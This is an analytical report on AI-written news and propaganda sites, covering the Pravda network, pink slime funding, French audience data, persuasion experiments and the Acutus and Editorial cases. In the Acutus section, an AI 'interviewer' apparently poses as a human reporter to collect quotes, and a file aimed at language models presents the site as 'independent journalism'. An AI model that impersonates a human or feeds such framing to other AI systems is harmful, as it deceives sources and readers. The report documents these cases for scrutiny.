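The Pravda network publishes far more than CopyCop but writes none of it. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reported that the research group CheckFirst had collected more than 15 million articles from 88 of the network's sites in 47 languages, an average of about 170,000 per site. The network uses AI mainly to translate the posts it copies, so a count of AI-written articles could reasonably leave it out.

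The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, Yevhen Shevchenko, in July 2025, but the network has kept publishing. In August 2026, LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian state centre for countering disinformation and the intelligence company Molfar had confirmed a link between Shevchenko and the network's technical infrastructure. The centre belongs to a party to the conflict, but its finding agrees with VIGINUM's.

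These findings identify a company that probably built or maintains the sites, but not who pays it. NewsGuard has called the network "well-funded" and "Moscow-based". The network's output alone is weak evidence of a large budget, because copying and translating text automatically costs little. The Russian state is the obvious beneficiary, since the sites republish its messages in dozens of languages, but the public evidence about payment is much weaker than it is for Dougan.

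Leaked files from another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, show more clearly what a client might want from such sites. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report on the files, which described a plan to use fake websites and copies of Wikipedia to make search engines and chatbots serve Russian propaganda. The agency is under US sanctions. The files are better evidence than Pravda's broken scrolling that such sites are aimed at search engines and chatbots rather than people, because they record an intention. They do not show that the Pravda network's operators had the same plan, or that the agency's plan worked.

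Other states also run covert campaigns. NewsGuard identified 294 fake accounts on the social network Threads meant to push Taiwanese voters towards China, and nearly 1,500 fake accounts that promoted India's government. Both campaigns relied on social media accounts, so they are little help in estimating what states spend on imitation news sites.

### Where attribution stops

Investigators who trace a site's funding usually begin with its technical links to other sites and then look for the companies behind them. Columbia Journalism Review's *'Pink slime' network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* (2022) linked several websites attacking the governor of Illinois to Metric Media through the internet addresses and analytics identifiers they shared with its news sites. State company records listed the same executives at several of the network's firms, and campaign finance filings showed which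 PACs had paid those firms.

Public records do not always settle who paid whom. Two PACs reported payments to a firm called Pipeline Advisors, but lawyers for one of the network's executives said that the firm had never received PAC money and had no relation to Pipeline Media. The lawyers did not respond when the researchers asked them to explain. The researchers also found no payment from the group CatholicVote, even though its return address appeared on newspapers that the network produced for a Kansas referendum on abortion. They suggested that federal rules might not have required anyone to report one.

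Non-profits can conceal the original donor. One Nation does not have to name the people who fund it. Donors Trust, which passes on money for conservative donors, gave the Metric Media Foundation $1.27 million in 2020. The foundation's finances show the gift, but not whose money it was. Non-profits' tax returns also take one to two years to become public, so much of what non-profits spent on such sites during the 2026 campaign will be disclosed only in 2027 or 2028.

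Technical evidence can connect a foreign network's site to a person but rarely to whoever gives the orders. Recorded Future found that a server in Russia almost certainly hosted both Dougan's personal projects and CopyCop sites. That supports his involvement but doesn't show whether a government played a role, which is why Recorded Future uses terms such as "likely" and "very likely" in its attributions.

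Internal documents can show who is behind a network of sites. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) sought the seizure of 32 domains belonging to Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that copied the websites of real news organisations. FBI investigators had obtained the Social Design Agency's project proposals and its notes of meetings with officials from Russia's Presidential Administration. The affidavit used these documents to identify Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official there, as directing the work. This is strong evidence of state control, but the affidavit mentions AI tools only in connection with some of the campaign's social media ads, so it is weak evidence that AI wrote the news articles.

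A later leak from the same agency may connect the two operations. In gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, researchers who track Russian influence campaigns argued that the files showed Storm-1516 coordinating with the Presidential Administration, and perhaps the administration coordinating with the GRU. If they are right, CopyCop had political supervisors as well as intelligence funding. The claim about the GRU is tentative, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence of payments in Dougan's own files.

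### Revenue or influence

AI-written news sites are more often run for revenue than for political influence. According to Waugh, the operators Manach has uncovered are largely search engine specialists seeking money from links or advertising. The sites that NewsGuard links to Storm-1516 make up only about an eighth of its list. No complete survey of motives exists, but the gap is wide enough that a survey would be unlikely to show influence to be the more common motive.

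A site's political content doesn't always reveal its owner's motive. NewsGuard found 73 TikTok accounts that used AI to publish thousands of fakes attacking Britain's prime minister, and concluded that the motive was profit. Website owners have the same incentive whenever political anger attracts clicks. Classifying sites only by whether they attack politicians would therefore overcount those with a political sponsor.

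A site's funders and its operators can have different motives. Metric Media's clients wanted to win elections and change policy, while the companies that served them charged for publishing, printing and consulting. SBDigital received nearly $1.5 million from Forward Majority's Michigan arm in 2022, mostly for digital advertising. A contractor can profit even if the candidate loses and hardly anyone reads the articles, as long as the client keeps paying. Partisan sites can therefore survive for years without an audience, and a sponsor's willingness to fund one is poor evidence that it works.

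## Who reads the sites and whether they change minds

Funding is a poor guide to how many people read the sites. The most reliable readership figures come from people who let software record the pages they open. French recordings show that commercial AI-written sites reach more than a third of the population, but each visitor spends only a few minutes a month on them. American recordings show that hardly anyone read pink slime sites, though they date from before ChatGPT.

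### The French audience study

Médiamétrie, which measures French media audiences, has studied AI-written news sites twice with Next and GESTE, a trade group for online publishers. GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) reported that 23 million people, nearly 40% of the French, visited at least one of 232 such sites in April 2026. The researchers started with Next's list of almost 15,000 sites and kept those that members of Médiamétrie's panel had visited in the previous year and that had either ranked among Google Discover's top 1,000 sites or been recommended by Microsoft's news portal MSN.

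Médiamétrie's panel has about 20,000 members. Software on their computers, phones and tablets records every site they visit. Médiamétrie weights the results to represent the whole population and combines them with sites' own traffic counts. A questionnaire would work badly because many readers don't know that AI wrote what they read.

The 232 sites are the successful ones, so their average audience is a poor guide to that of the other 14,000 or more. Even among successful sites, a few attract most of the readers. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025), the first edition of the study, used data from October 2025 and found that 87% of the sites had fewer than 250,000 visitors that month, while one publisher's sites together reached 7.3 million people, almost half of the total audience.

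That total was 15.7 million in October 2025, so the audience grew by 46% in six months. From January to October 2025, it had stayed between 13.8 and 16.0 million a month. Some of the later growth may come from a change in the list of sites, because the first edition left out sites that had succeeded only on MSN.

The percentages exaggerate the growth slightly. The first edition gave the October audience as 24.5% of everyone aged two and over. The newer figure of nearly 40% seems to refer to people aged 11 and over. Médiamétrie's *Audience Internet Global en France en avril 2026* (2026) put the number of internet users in April at 56.3 million, or 96% of people aged 11 and over. That implies 58.6 million people in this age group, and the April audience of 23 million is 39% of them. As a share of everyone aged two and over, the April audience was about 36%.

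### Why reach is not attention

Anyone who opens one page during the month counts as a visitor, even if they close it at once. Krug and Manach's daily averages for October 2025 better indicate how much people read.

| Daily average, October 2025 | News sites | AI-written sites |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 17.3 million | 1.7 million |
| Pages opened | 170.8 million | 4.4 million |
| Pages per visitor | 10 | 3 |
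| Time per visitor | 11 min 14 s | 1 min 15 s |
| Time per page | 1 min 8 s | 25 s |

Multiplying visitors by time spent gives about 3.2 million hours a day for news sites and 36,000 for AI-written sites, or 1.1% as much. The average monthly visitor used the AI-written sites on three or four days, for a little over four minutes in total. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read 100 words, roughly a headline and two paragraphs, in 25 seconds.

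The gap probably narrowed by April 2026 but remained large. GESTE gave an audience of 3.5 million without stating the period. If this is a daily average, as seems likely, the audience had doubled since October. Visitors still spent less time on each page than readers of traditional media and opened a third as many pages.

A short visit can still leave an impression, especially if the falsehood is in the headline. Someone who reads only that the government will confiscate savings has read the whole claim and may miss any qualification further down. The short visit times are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that these sites persuade people through argument than against the idea that they spread rumours.

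Readers of the AI-written sites are older than those of ordinary news sites. In October 2025, people aged 65 and over made up 43% of daily visitors to the AI-written sites, compared with 35% for ordinary news sites. People aged 50 to 64 made up another 31% of daily visitors to the AI-written sites. Only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 visited any of the AI-written sites that month.

Most of these readers also see real journalism. GESTE's *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l'IA* (2025) reported that 84% of the visitors also use at least one news site each day, compared with 36% of all internet users. This fits the sceptics' view that people mix sources of different quality rather than rely on these sites alone, though some of the other 16% may do so.

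Few visitors seem to go looking for the sites. In October 2025, 77% of visits came immediately after a visit to a Google service and 10% after a visit to one of Meta's platforms. By April 2026, Google's share was just over 60% and Meta's was 17%. Audiences that depend this much on recommendations can disappear quickly when a platform changes its rules and form just as quickly around new sites.

### Partisan sites and their readers

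Most of the French sites exist to earn money, so their audience figures can't be applied to partisan sites. The best evidence on partisan sites comes from the United States. *The Consumption of Pink Slime Journalism*, by Moore, Dahlke and colleagues, analysed the web browsing of American adults in the months around the 2020 election. Only 3.7% of them visited a pink slime site, while 36.4% visited a local news site and 39.1% a known misinformation site, according to the Local News Initiative's *As 'pink slime' aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023). The person who read the most pink slime read ten articles.

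Template stories, on subjects such as petrol prices and professional licences, made up well over half of what the pink slime outlets published, but nobody in the data read any of them. The number of stories Metric Media publishes therefore greatly overstates how much people read it. People under 30 and Biden supporters were more likely than others to visit pink slime sites, perhaps partly because the researchers also counted Courier Newsroom, a left-leaning network that is open about its politics.

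Moore and colleagues found no link between living in a place without a local newspaper and visiting pink slime sites. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues tested the same idea in *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts*, using data from millions of users of Microsoft's Edge browser in August and September 2021. They compared counties with and without a local newspaper, adjusting for population, income, education, race, broadband access and Republican vote share. Pink slime received almost no traffic in either group. Residents of counties without a newspaper viewed slightly less of it, but the difference could be due to chance. These residents may have turned to national news instead, but only one of the three statistical models showed a clear increase.

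These results weaken the supply view where it looked strongest. If losing a newspaper made people want anything resembling local news, the imitations should have done better in counties that had lost one. However, people can't get into the habit of reading a site they never come across, and in 2021 the operators had done little to promote their sites.

Both studies also predate generative AI and the growth of AI-written sites in Discover. The Edge data come from desktop computers in a period without a national election. In France, 89% of daily visitors used a phone or tablet, so a study of desktop browsing there would have missed most of the audience. Neither study counts people who saw a site's headline in a Facebook advert without clicking, as happened with the Morning Mirror's Michigan ads. They also leave out the paper editions that Metric Media mailed to voters in 2022.

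The available reports also describe small audiences for AI-written propaganda. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* reported that a long-running Kremlin campaign was using AI to create phony news sites but reached few people. Repeating Moore and colleagues' study on phones during the 2026 midterms would be much more informative.

### How a claim outgrows its site

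A site with few readers can still start a story that millions of people hear. The operators of DC Weekly, a forerunner of the CopyCop sites, invented a story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts and published it among thousands of rewritten news articles. An influencer or a friendly outlet could then link to what looked like an American news report. *Generative propaganda* recounts that tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the story on social media.

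An American pink slime site had a similar success in May 2022. West Cook News, a Metric Media site for the suburbs west of Chicago, falsely reported that a high school was introducing race-based grading. The school denied it, but the story spread on social media and through national conservative outlets. The site kept covering the subject and gave Darren Bailey, a Republican candidate for governor, space to attack the school's "'woke' ideology".

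Penny Abernathy, who studies local news at Northwestern University, told the Local News Initiative that getting a story picked up this way is "the whole goal of these sites". Philip Napoli of Duke University described sites that lie dormant until a political moment arrives. If they are right, average traffic over a year is a poor measure of a site's influence, which may depend on one story in one week.

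But few stories from these sites spread widely. DC Weekly published 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, and researchers credit it with spreading just over a dozen invented stories in all. Nikki Usher of the University of San Diego called viral pink slime stories "few and far between". Because observers don't hear about the stories that fail, they can't use a list of famous cases to estimate how likely a story is to spread.

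The site's contribution is also hard to measure, because an influencer with a large following could post a forged document directly. A page that resembles a newspaper may make the claim easier to believe and give a politician something to cite, but nobody has compared how far similar claims spread with and without one. Until someone does, the size of a viral story's audience reflects the influencer's reach at least as much as the site's.

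### Experiments with AI-written articles

An article can change someone's mind only if that person receives its message and then accepts it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. Browsing data are evidence about the first step, while most experiments test only the second because they pay people to read the message.

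In the earliest major experiment on AI-written propaganda, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues collected six short articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall, and another that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. For each article, the researchers gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, a sentence or two containing the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. The model then wrote three new versions.

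In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took part in the study. Each rated their agreement with the main claims of four articles they had not read, then read articles on two other subjects and rated those claims. Of those who had not read an article, 24.4% agreed with its claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

A little human help made GPT-3's articles about as persuasive as the originals. Two of its 18 articles failed to make the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%. With better-written prompts, agreement was 46.4%. When the researchers also picked the most persuasive of the three versions on each subject, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the originals. That figure is probably too high, because they picked the articles using the same responses they then reported, which favours articles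 that did well by luck.

The 19-point increase is large for reasons that would not hold outside the experiment. Participants knew little about most of the subjects, had to look at the article, and answered immediately afterwards. Some of those who "agreed" that Saudi Arabia had made a promise may only have been repeating what they had just read. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could write propaganda nearly as well as the people running those campaigns, but not how many readers such articles would convince on a website, or for how long.

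*Generative propaganda*, by Morgan Wack and colleagues, came closer to real conditions by studying what DC Weekly published. Until September 2023, the site's operators copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT with few changes. On 20 September they began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles, which now came largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The model also scored articles for importance, which presumably helped the operators choose what to publish.

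Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the pre-AI period. The researchers measured variety by using software to sort text into 28 topics and calculating the entropy of each article's topic mix, which is higher when an article is spread across more topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Coverage of guns and crime also increased, even after the researchers accounted for news of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

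The persuasion test used ten randomly chosen articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. Researchers showed them to 880 American adults and asked how much they agreed with each article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Both sets of articles substantially increased agreement. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and credibility ratings were practically the same.

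The operators changed their sources when they adopted AI, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. Even with higher output and equal persuasiveness, the sites would have 2.4 times the influence only if people also read 2.4 times as much, which the study did not measure.

A rough calculation combines the two steps:

average effect on the population = share who read the message × effect on each reader

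Multiplying Moore and colleagues' 3.7% reach by Goldstein and colleagues' 19.1 points gives an average effect of 0.7 percentage points. This is a high estimate because it assumes that everyone who visited a site read a strong piece of propaganda making the same claim, and that the effect lasted. With the French reach of 39%, the same formula gives 7.4 points, but visitors there were spread across some 200 sites and many subjects, so very few would have read the same political claim. Even a correct figure would describe belief in one claim, which is much easier to change than a vote.

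### Why chatbots are more persuasive than articles

Experiments on conversations with AI find stronger effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven recent models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI systems had out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real money for Save the Children.

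Results from long conversations with chatbots are a poor guide to how well a partisan site can persuade readers, even if the same model writes the text. A chatbot can answer the particular objection a person raises, whereas an article can only address objections predicted in advance. The conversations also hold people's attention for longer than the 25 seconds that French readers spent on each page.

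*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion requires participants to see the persuasive material. The chatbot experiments share this limitation, since voters rarely choose to debate a campaign's chatbot. Voters do ask chatbots for information, however, and the answers can draw on partisan sites.

### Whether readers can tell the difference

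Readers seem to find imitation local news about as acceptable as real local news. Kevin DeLuca's team at Yale showed people real local news sites and algorithmically generated ones, and 46% preferred the generated sites, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert*. Another group first received a tip sheet on checking bylines and finding out who runs a site. They used the advice, but 41% still preferred the generated sites.

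If people had chosen at random, the figure would have been 50%, so the real newspapers had only a slight advantage. Participants who preferred the imitation were not necessarily fooled, since some may have recognised it and liked it anyway, perhaps because it carried fewer intrusive ads. The tip sheet changed the choice of about one person in 20, which suggests that knowing how to check a source does not make people care much about the result.

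In an earlier American survey experiment on credibility, participants saw the same headline attributed to a fake local newspaper, a fake local website or a real local television station. They found the fake website as credible as the television station, but the fake newspaper less credible than either. Operators may therefore gain little by calling a site the "Times" or the "Chronicle", as many do.

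Neither experiment measured what happens when people come across a site by chance in a feed. Readers there see a headline, a picture and a small logo, with no tip sheet and little reason to look further. They may be easier to deceive, but they are also paying less attention to the message.

### Whether AI labels reduce belief

Telling readers that AI wrote a text has little effect on whether it persuades them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and a third group nothing about the author.

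The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. Yet the effect was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, and almost the same as with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

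The study can't rule out a modest effect from the AI label. Within the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the message's influence by up to 2.9 points compared with the human label, or almost a third. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, which matters for news sites because about three-quarters of daily visitors to the French AI-written sites were 50 or older.

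The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the experiment's messages, which concerned policies on which few people had firm views. "Expert AI model" is also a flattering description. A label reading "this site invents its reporters" would be much more damaging and might work better. Readers of a partisan site may find the sponsor's name more useful than knowing that AI wrote the text.

### Trust in real newspapers

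A field experiment at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper, suggests that fear of AI fakes can lower people's trust in a newspaper while making them use it more. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, randomly gave 17,199 readers one of two picture quizzes. One asked them to tell AI-generated images from real photographs, and the other asked where real photographs had been taken. Readers scored an average of 28% on the AI quiz and 88% on the other.

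Readers who took the AI quiz became 0.31 standard deviations more worried about misinformation. They also trusted every news source they were asked about slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. The researchers also tracked about 6,000 participants on the newspaper's website. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited 2.5% more often than the others. After five months, they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions.

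The researchers' explanation is that people want a reliable source more when the alternatives get worse, even if they trust everything a little less. This helps resolve the tension in the supply view between the claim that the sites deceive readers and the claim that they destroy trust. Newspapers may keep their readers even when surveys show that trust has fallen.

However, 94% of the participants already subscribed to a respected national paper, and the quiz was about pictures. A small local paper with few subscribers may not benefit in the same way. The quiz also came from the newspaper, so it may have reminded readers what they were paying for, which reading an AI-written site does not do.

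### Lost readers and revenue

Most of the decline in real news outlets' revenue came before AI-written sites existed. Steven Brill, a co-founder of NewsGuard, noted in *The new pink slime media* that American newspapers' revenue from advertising and circulation fell from $57.4 billion in 2003 to $20.6 billion in 2020. He describes the imitation sites as moving into the gap that newspapers left. On his account, the sites began as a consequence of the decline, though they may have added to it since.

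Publishers also attribute their losses to other causes. Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain* (2026) reported that digital advertising revenue at USA Today Co. fell 3% from a year earlier, to $80.9 million, in the first quarter of 2026. Executives blamed fewer page views and a weak market for programmatic advertising. Google's AI summaries, which answer queries above the search results, are another cause. The Swiss newspaper Le Temps told mind Media (2026) that its click rate on news queries had fallen 40% since the summaries arrived in March 2025, although its total audience was stable.

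Advertisers have far more places to advertise than they once did. The French Sénat's *Les zones grises de l'information* (2026) quotes the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who argues that publishers no longer have market power over readers or advertisers. Newspapers would face that problem even without AI-written sites.

None of these figures measures the harm from AI-written sites alone, but the French audience data allow a rough estimate. The sites in the October 2025 study received 4.4 million page views a day, or 1.6 billion a year. At ad rates of $1 to $10 per 1,000 views, they would earn between $1.6 million and $16 million a year, which newspapers would gain if all the views went to them instead.

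The loss could be larger, because someone who reaches a newspaper's site tends to read more pages. If each of the 1.7 million daily visitors had instead opened ten pages on a news site, publishers would have gained 17 million page views a day, about 10% of their traffic. But most of these people already visit a news site every day and would not have read twice as much. The loss in October was therefore probably well below 10% of page views, though it may have grown with the audience since then.

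The losses would also vary between outlets. An outlet that depends on Discover competes directly with the AI-written sites for each recommendation, while one that depends on subscriptions hardly competes with them. An outlet can also lose the readers an expensive investigation would have attracted when one of these sites copies it. Neither kind of loss would be visible in national averages.

### A field experiment on persuasion

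To find out whether partisan sites change minds, researchers need to randomly vary how much people see of them in everyday life. It would be unethical to publish deceptive articles for this purpose, but researchers could ethically hide existing ones. A free browser extension from Next already warns users when they open a listed AI-written site. A similar tool could hide links to known partisan sites for a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and only record visits for the rest.

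Before an election, the researchers would survey both groups about candidates, trust in local news and a set of specific claims. They would add new claims as the sites published them, along with similar claims that no site had carried. If the groups differed only on the published claims, that would be strong evidence that the sites had caused the difference. The researchers would repeat the survey after the election and again two months later to see whether the effect lasted.

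Such a study would need to recruit people who actually read these sites. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / expected difference)²

A study of whether the sites change minds needs many more people when few of them read the sites. Suppose that opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, and that reading the sites moves a person by 10 points. If everyone in the study read the sites, 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the customary 5% significance level. In a sample of the general public where only 3.7% read them, the average difference would be 0.37 points, and the same chance would require about 73,000 people per group. If reading the sites moved a person by only one point, a study made up entirely of readers would need 10,000 per group.

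If 3.7% of the people screened are readers, finding 20,000 readers would mean screening about 540,000 people, more than most universities could manage. Google or Meta could run the study by withholding recommendations of the listed sites from a random selection of users and inviting some users from each group to take the surveys.

An experiment that hid a site from some people but not others would understate the site's influence if a senator repeated its claim on television, because both groups would hear it. To capture this kind of spread, Meta could withhold the sites' ads and links from everyone in randomly chosen towns, then compare beliefs and votes there with those in other towns. This design would still miss the effect of a story that spread nationally, like the one about the yachts.

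## What the sites do to public understanding of AI risk

The persuasion experiments so far concerned subjects such as the war in Ukraine and student athletes. A few companies have a great deal to gain or lose from what voters and legislators believe about AI. Two AI-written sites that came to light in 2026 pushed readers in opposite directions on AI risk. The Wire by Acutus attacked people who warn about AI, and The Editorial made up a disaster and blamed it on AI.

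A site can distort public understanding of AI risk in at least four ways. It can publish false claims about what AI has done. It can create a false balance of opinion by presenting one interest group's position as the view of many independent experts. Its operators can fake public support or opposition, for example by inventing activists, and they can harass the people journalists rely on as sources. The first three have no effect unless somebody sees them, but harassment can work even if the site has no readers.

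### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen, asking for comment on a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the story's full title in advance, framed the subject in loaded terms, came from a generic address and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes the project as an AI safety non-profit.

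Johnston could find no such reporter. Johnston reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the publication had opened on 29 December 2025 and run 94 articles in less than four months, without bylines, a masthead or named editors. It described its work as "expert-sourced journalism". Pangram labelled 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and the remaining three articles as written by people.

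The site's code is even better evidence than the detector. Acutus had left its editorial tools in the code that browsers download to display its pages. The tools included a box for background information that the AI would use to write a story, a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask, and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Johnston concluded that Michael Chen was probably this interviewer, which would explain why he offered only a written exchange.

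Another public address on the site returned the editing record of every article. Software had checked each draft for style, accurate quotation and sourcing, and listed the problems it found. In the median article, the first and last problems were resolved 44 seconds apart, and publication followed 10 seconds later. Forty-two of the 94 articles were published with the status "needs_revision". Someone may have read the drafts before starting on the corrections, and the status may not have updated afterwards, but 44 seconds is too short to check many facts against their sources.

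Many of the quotations seem to have come from existing web pages, though at least one source replied when the site contacted them. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with "a number of independent journalists", but if Johnston has read the code correctly, he had been talking to a program.

About 15% of the articles, or roughly 14, were about AI. They cast doubt on Anthropic, criticised both Democratic and Republican states for regulating AI, and blamed violence against OpenAI on the rhetoric of journalists and grassroots organisers. Other articles favoured drug makers, the cryptocurrency industry and Republican Senate candidates. Johnston thought that more than a third of all the articles read like paid advocacy, and that only a public relations firm's client list was likely to connect such subjects.

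### From the site to the super PAC

Johnston's preferred firm was Novus Public Affairs, whose president, Patrick Hynes, is a Republican operative in New Hampshire. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and Hynes had written or shared two of them. One article quoted him praising the state's governor, and a surprising number of others concerned New Hampshire and Maine. Several articles matched the interests of Novus's clients. For an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, the site's internal log listed "PhRMA statements" as a source. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group, is a Novus client.

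Novus also lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports politicians friendly to the AI industry. When the super PAC launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) put its funding at $100 million and named OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as backers. Johnston inferred from these links that the super PAC "may be using Acutus" to promote its agenda. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore called the connection to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun".

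The super PAC's reply strengthened part of the case by connecting Acutus to one of the super PAC's own contractors, a link that Novus's client list could not establish. In a statement reprinted by the newsletter Obsolete, the super PAC said, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article". It added that a "third-party vendor" appeared to have used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. It did not name the vendor or describe the work.

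OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, stated that the company had given nothing to any super PAC and that Brockman and his wife had personally supported the super PAC Leading the Future. It added that OpenAI does not direct the group's activities or have "visibility into their operations", and that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing (fake grassroots support).

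Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's sister non-profit, Build American AI, had described the arrangement differently. The non-profit does not have to disclose its donors, but on 3 May he texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". A spokesman for the super PAC replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the super PAC but was no longer involved.

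Leamer may have used "OpenAI" to mean Brockman, who with his wife had given $25 million. That would reconcile Leamer's first message with the denials, though the phrase "corporate funders" fits that reading less well.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the articles | Site code, editing records, detector results | Documented |
| Novus ran the site | Hynes's posts, the quotation, overlap with clients | Inferred |
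| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus's client list | Documented |
| Targeted Victory's head co-founded the super PAC | Press reports | Documented |
| A contractor of the super PAC used the site | The super PAC's statement | Documented, though the statement says only that this "appears" to be so |
| The super PAC ordered the AI articles | Their arguments matched its own | Inferred; the super PAC denies knowing of the site |
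| Brockman funded the super PAC | OpenAI's statement | Documented |
| OpenAI funded or directed the site | Leamer's messages, Lehane's early role | Inferred; OpenAI denies funding or directing the super PAC |

If a conclusion depends on three independent inferences, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 51%. The evidence makes it likely that someone paid by the super PAC used Acutus, but it is far from enough to show that OpenAI knew.

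The Midas Project campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, so it has an interest in this story. Johnston also says that the same political network had targeted him with an anonymous account on X. Neither point casts much doubt on his findings about the code, which anyone could have checked when he published, but his conclusions about money deserve more caution. His article extends the claim from the super PAC to the company itself, which he writes "appears to be funding" an AI-powered fake news organisation. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems and was one of the site's targets, then described OpenAI as the likely backer in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. People who read only PauseAI's summary would have come away with a firmer claim than the evidence supports.

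### Who might have read it

Almost nobody visited Acutus or shared its articles, and the site published nothing new between Johnston's investigation and Plagiarism Today's article about it. Far more people probably read about Acutus in the technology press than read its articles. If that coverage changed anyone's view of AI companies, the change was presumably for the worse.

The operators may also have hoped to reach readers through other publishers and AI systems. Acutus offered its articles free to any publisher as a "wire service", so a story could have appeared under a more familiar name, although Johnston mentions no outlet that took one. The site's settings allowed AI companies' crawlers, and a file written for language models described the site's contents as "independent journalism".

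Legislators and their staff are another possible audience. The article that quoted Fuller, on hiring people for skills rather than degrees, appeared eight days before a bill on the subject went to the House floor. The article attacking pharmacy benefit managers came ten days before President Trump signed a law reforming their business. An article can matter if even one lobbyist sends it to one office. However, there is no evidence that any official read either article, and the timing may be coincidence, since a site that publishes almost daily on current legislation will often run a story shortly before a vote.

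### False facts

The clearest case of a false fact about AI comes from The Editorial. In mid-2026 the site published a story about 1819 News, a conservative outlet in Alabama. The story claimed that a media chain had bought 47 local newspapers and replaced their journalists with AI, and that every paper had then closed. A blogger who writes about technology and news repeated the claim in *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, then added a correction at the top. Some of the listed newspapers still appeared to exist, and the reporters who had supposedly covered the closures might not be real.

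Others in journalism also believed the story. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, wondered why a spam site would bother to invent something about weekly newspapers in Alabama. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* quotes his question, which still has no good answer. The site's owner appears to be a Finn who runs a business alone.

The hoax worked partly because it resembled real events. Brown Brothers Media had already done something similar. In November 2026, executives at McClatchy, a 169-year-old newspaper company, told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business model. McClatchy had already cut its newsrooms heavily and planned to rebuild itself around AI, as Keierleber (2026) reported in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. Someone who believed The Editorial would have been roughly right that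 publishers were replacing reporters with AI, but wrong about the 47 newspapers and what a named company had done. The error matters most to that company and to anyone who cites the 47 closures as evidence of what happens when AI takes over a newsroom.

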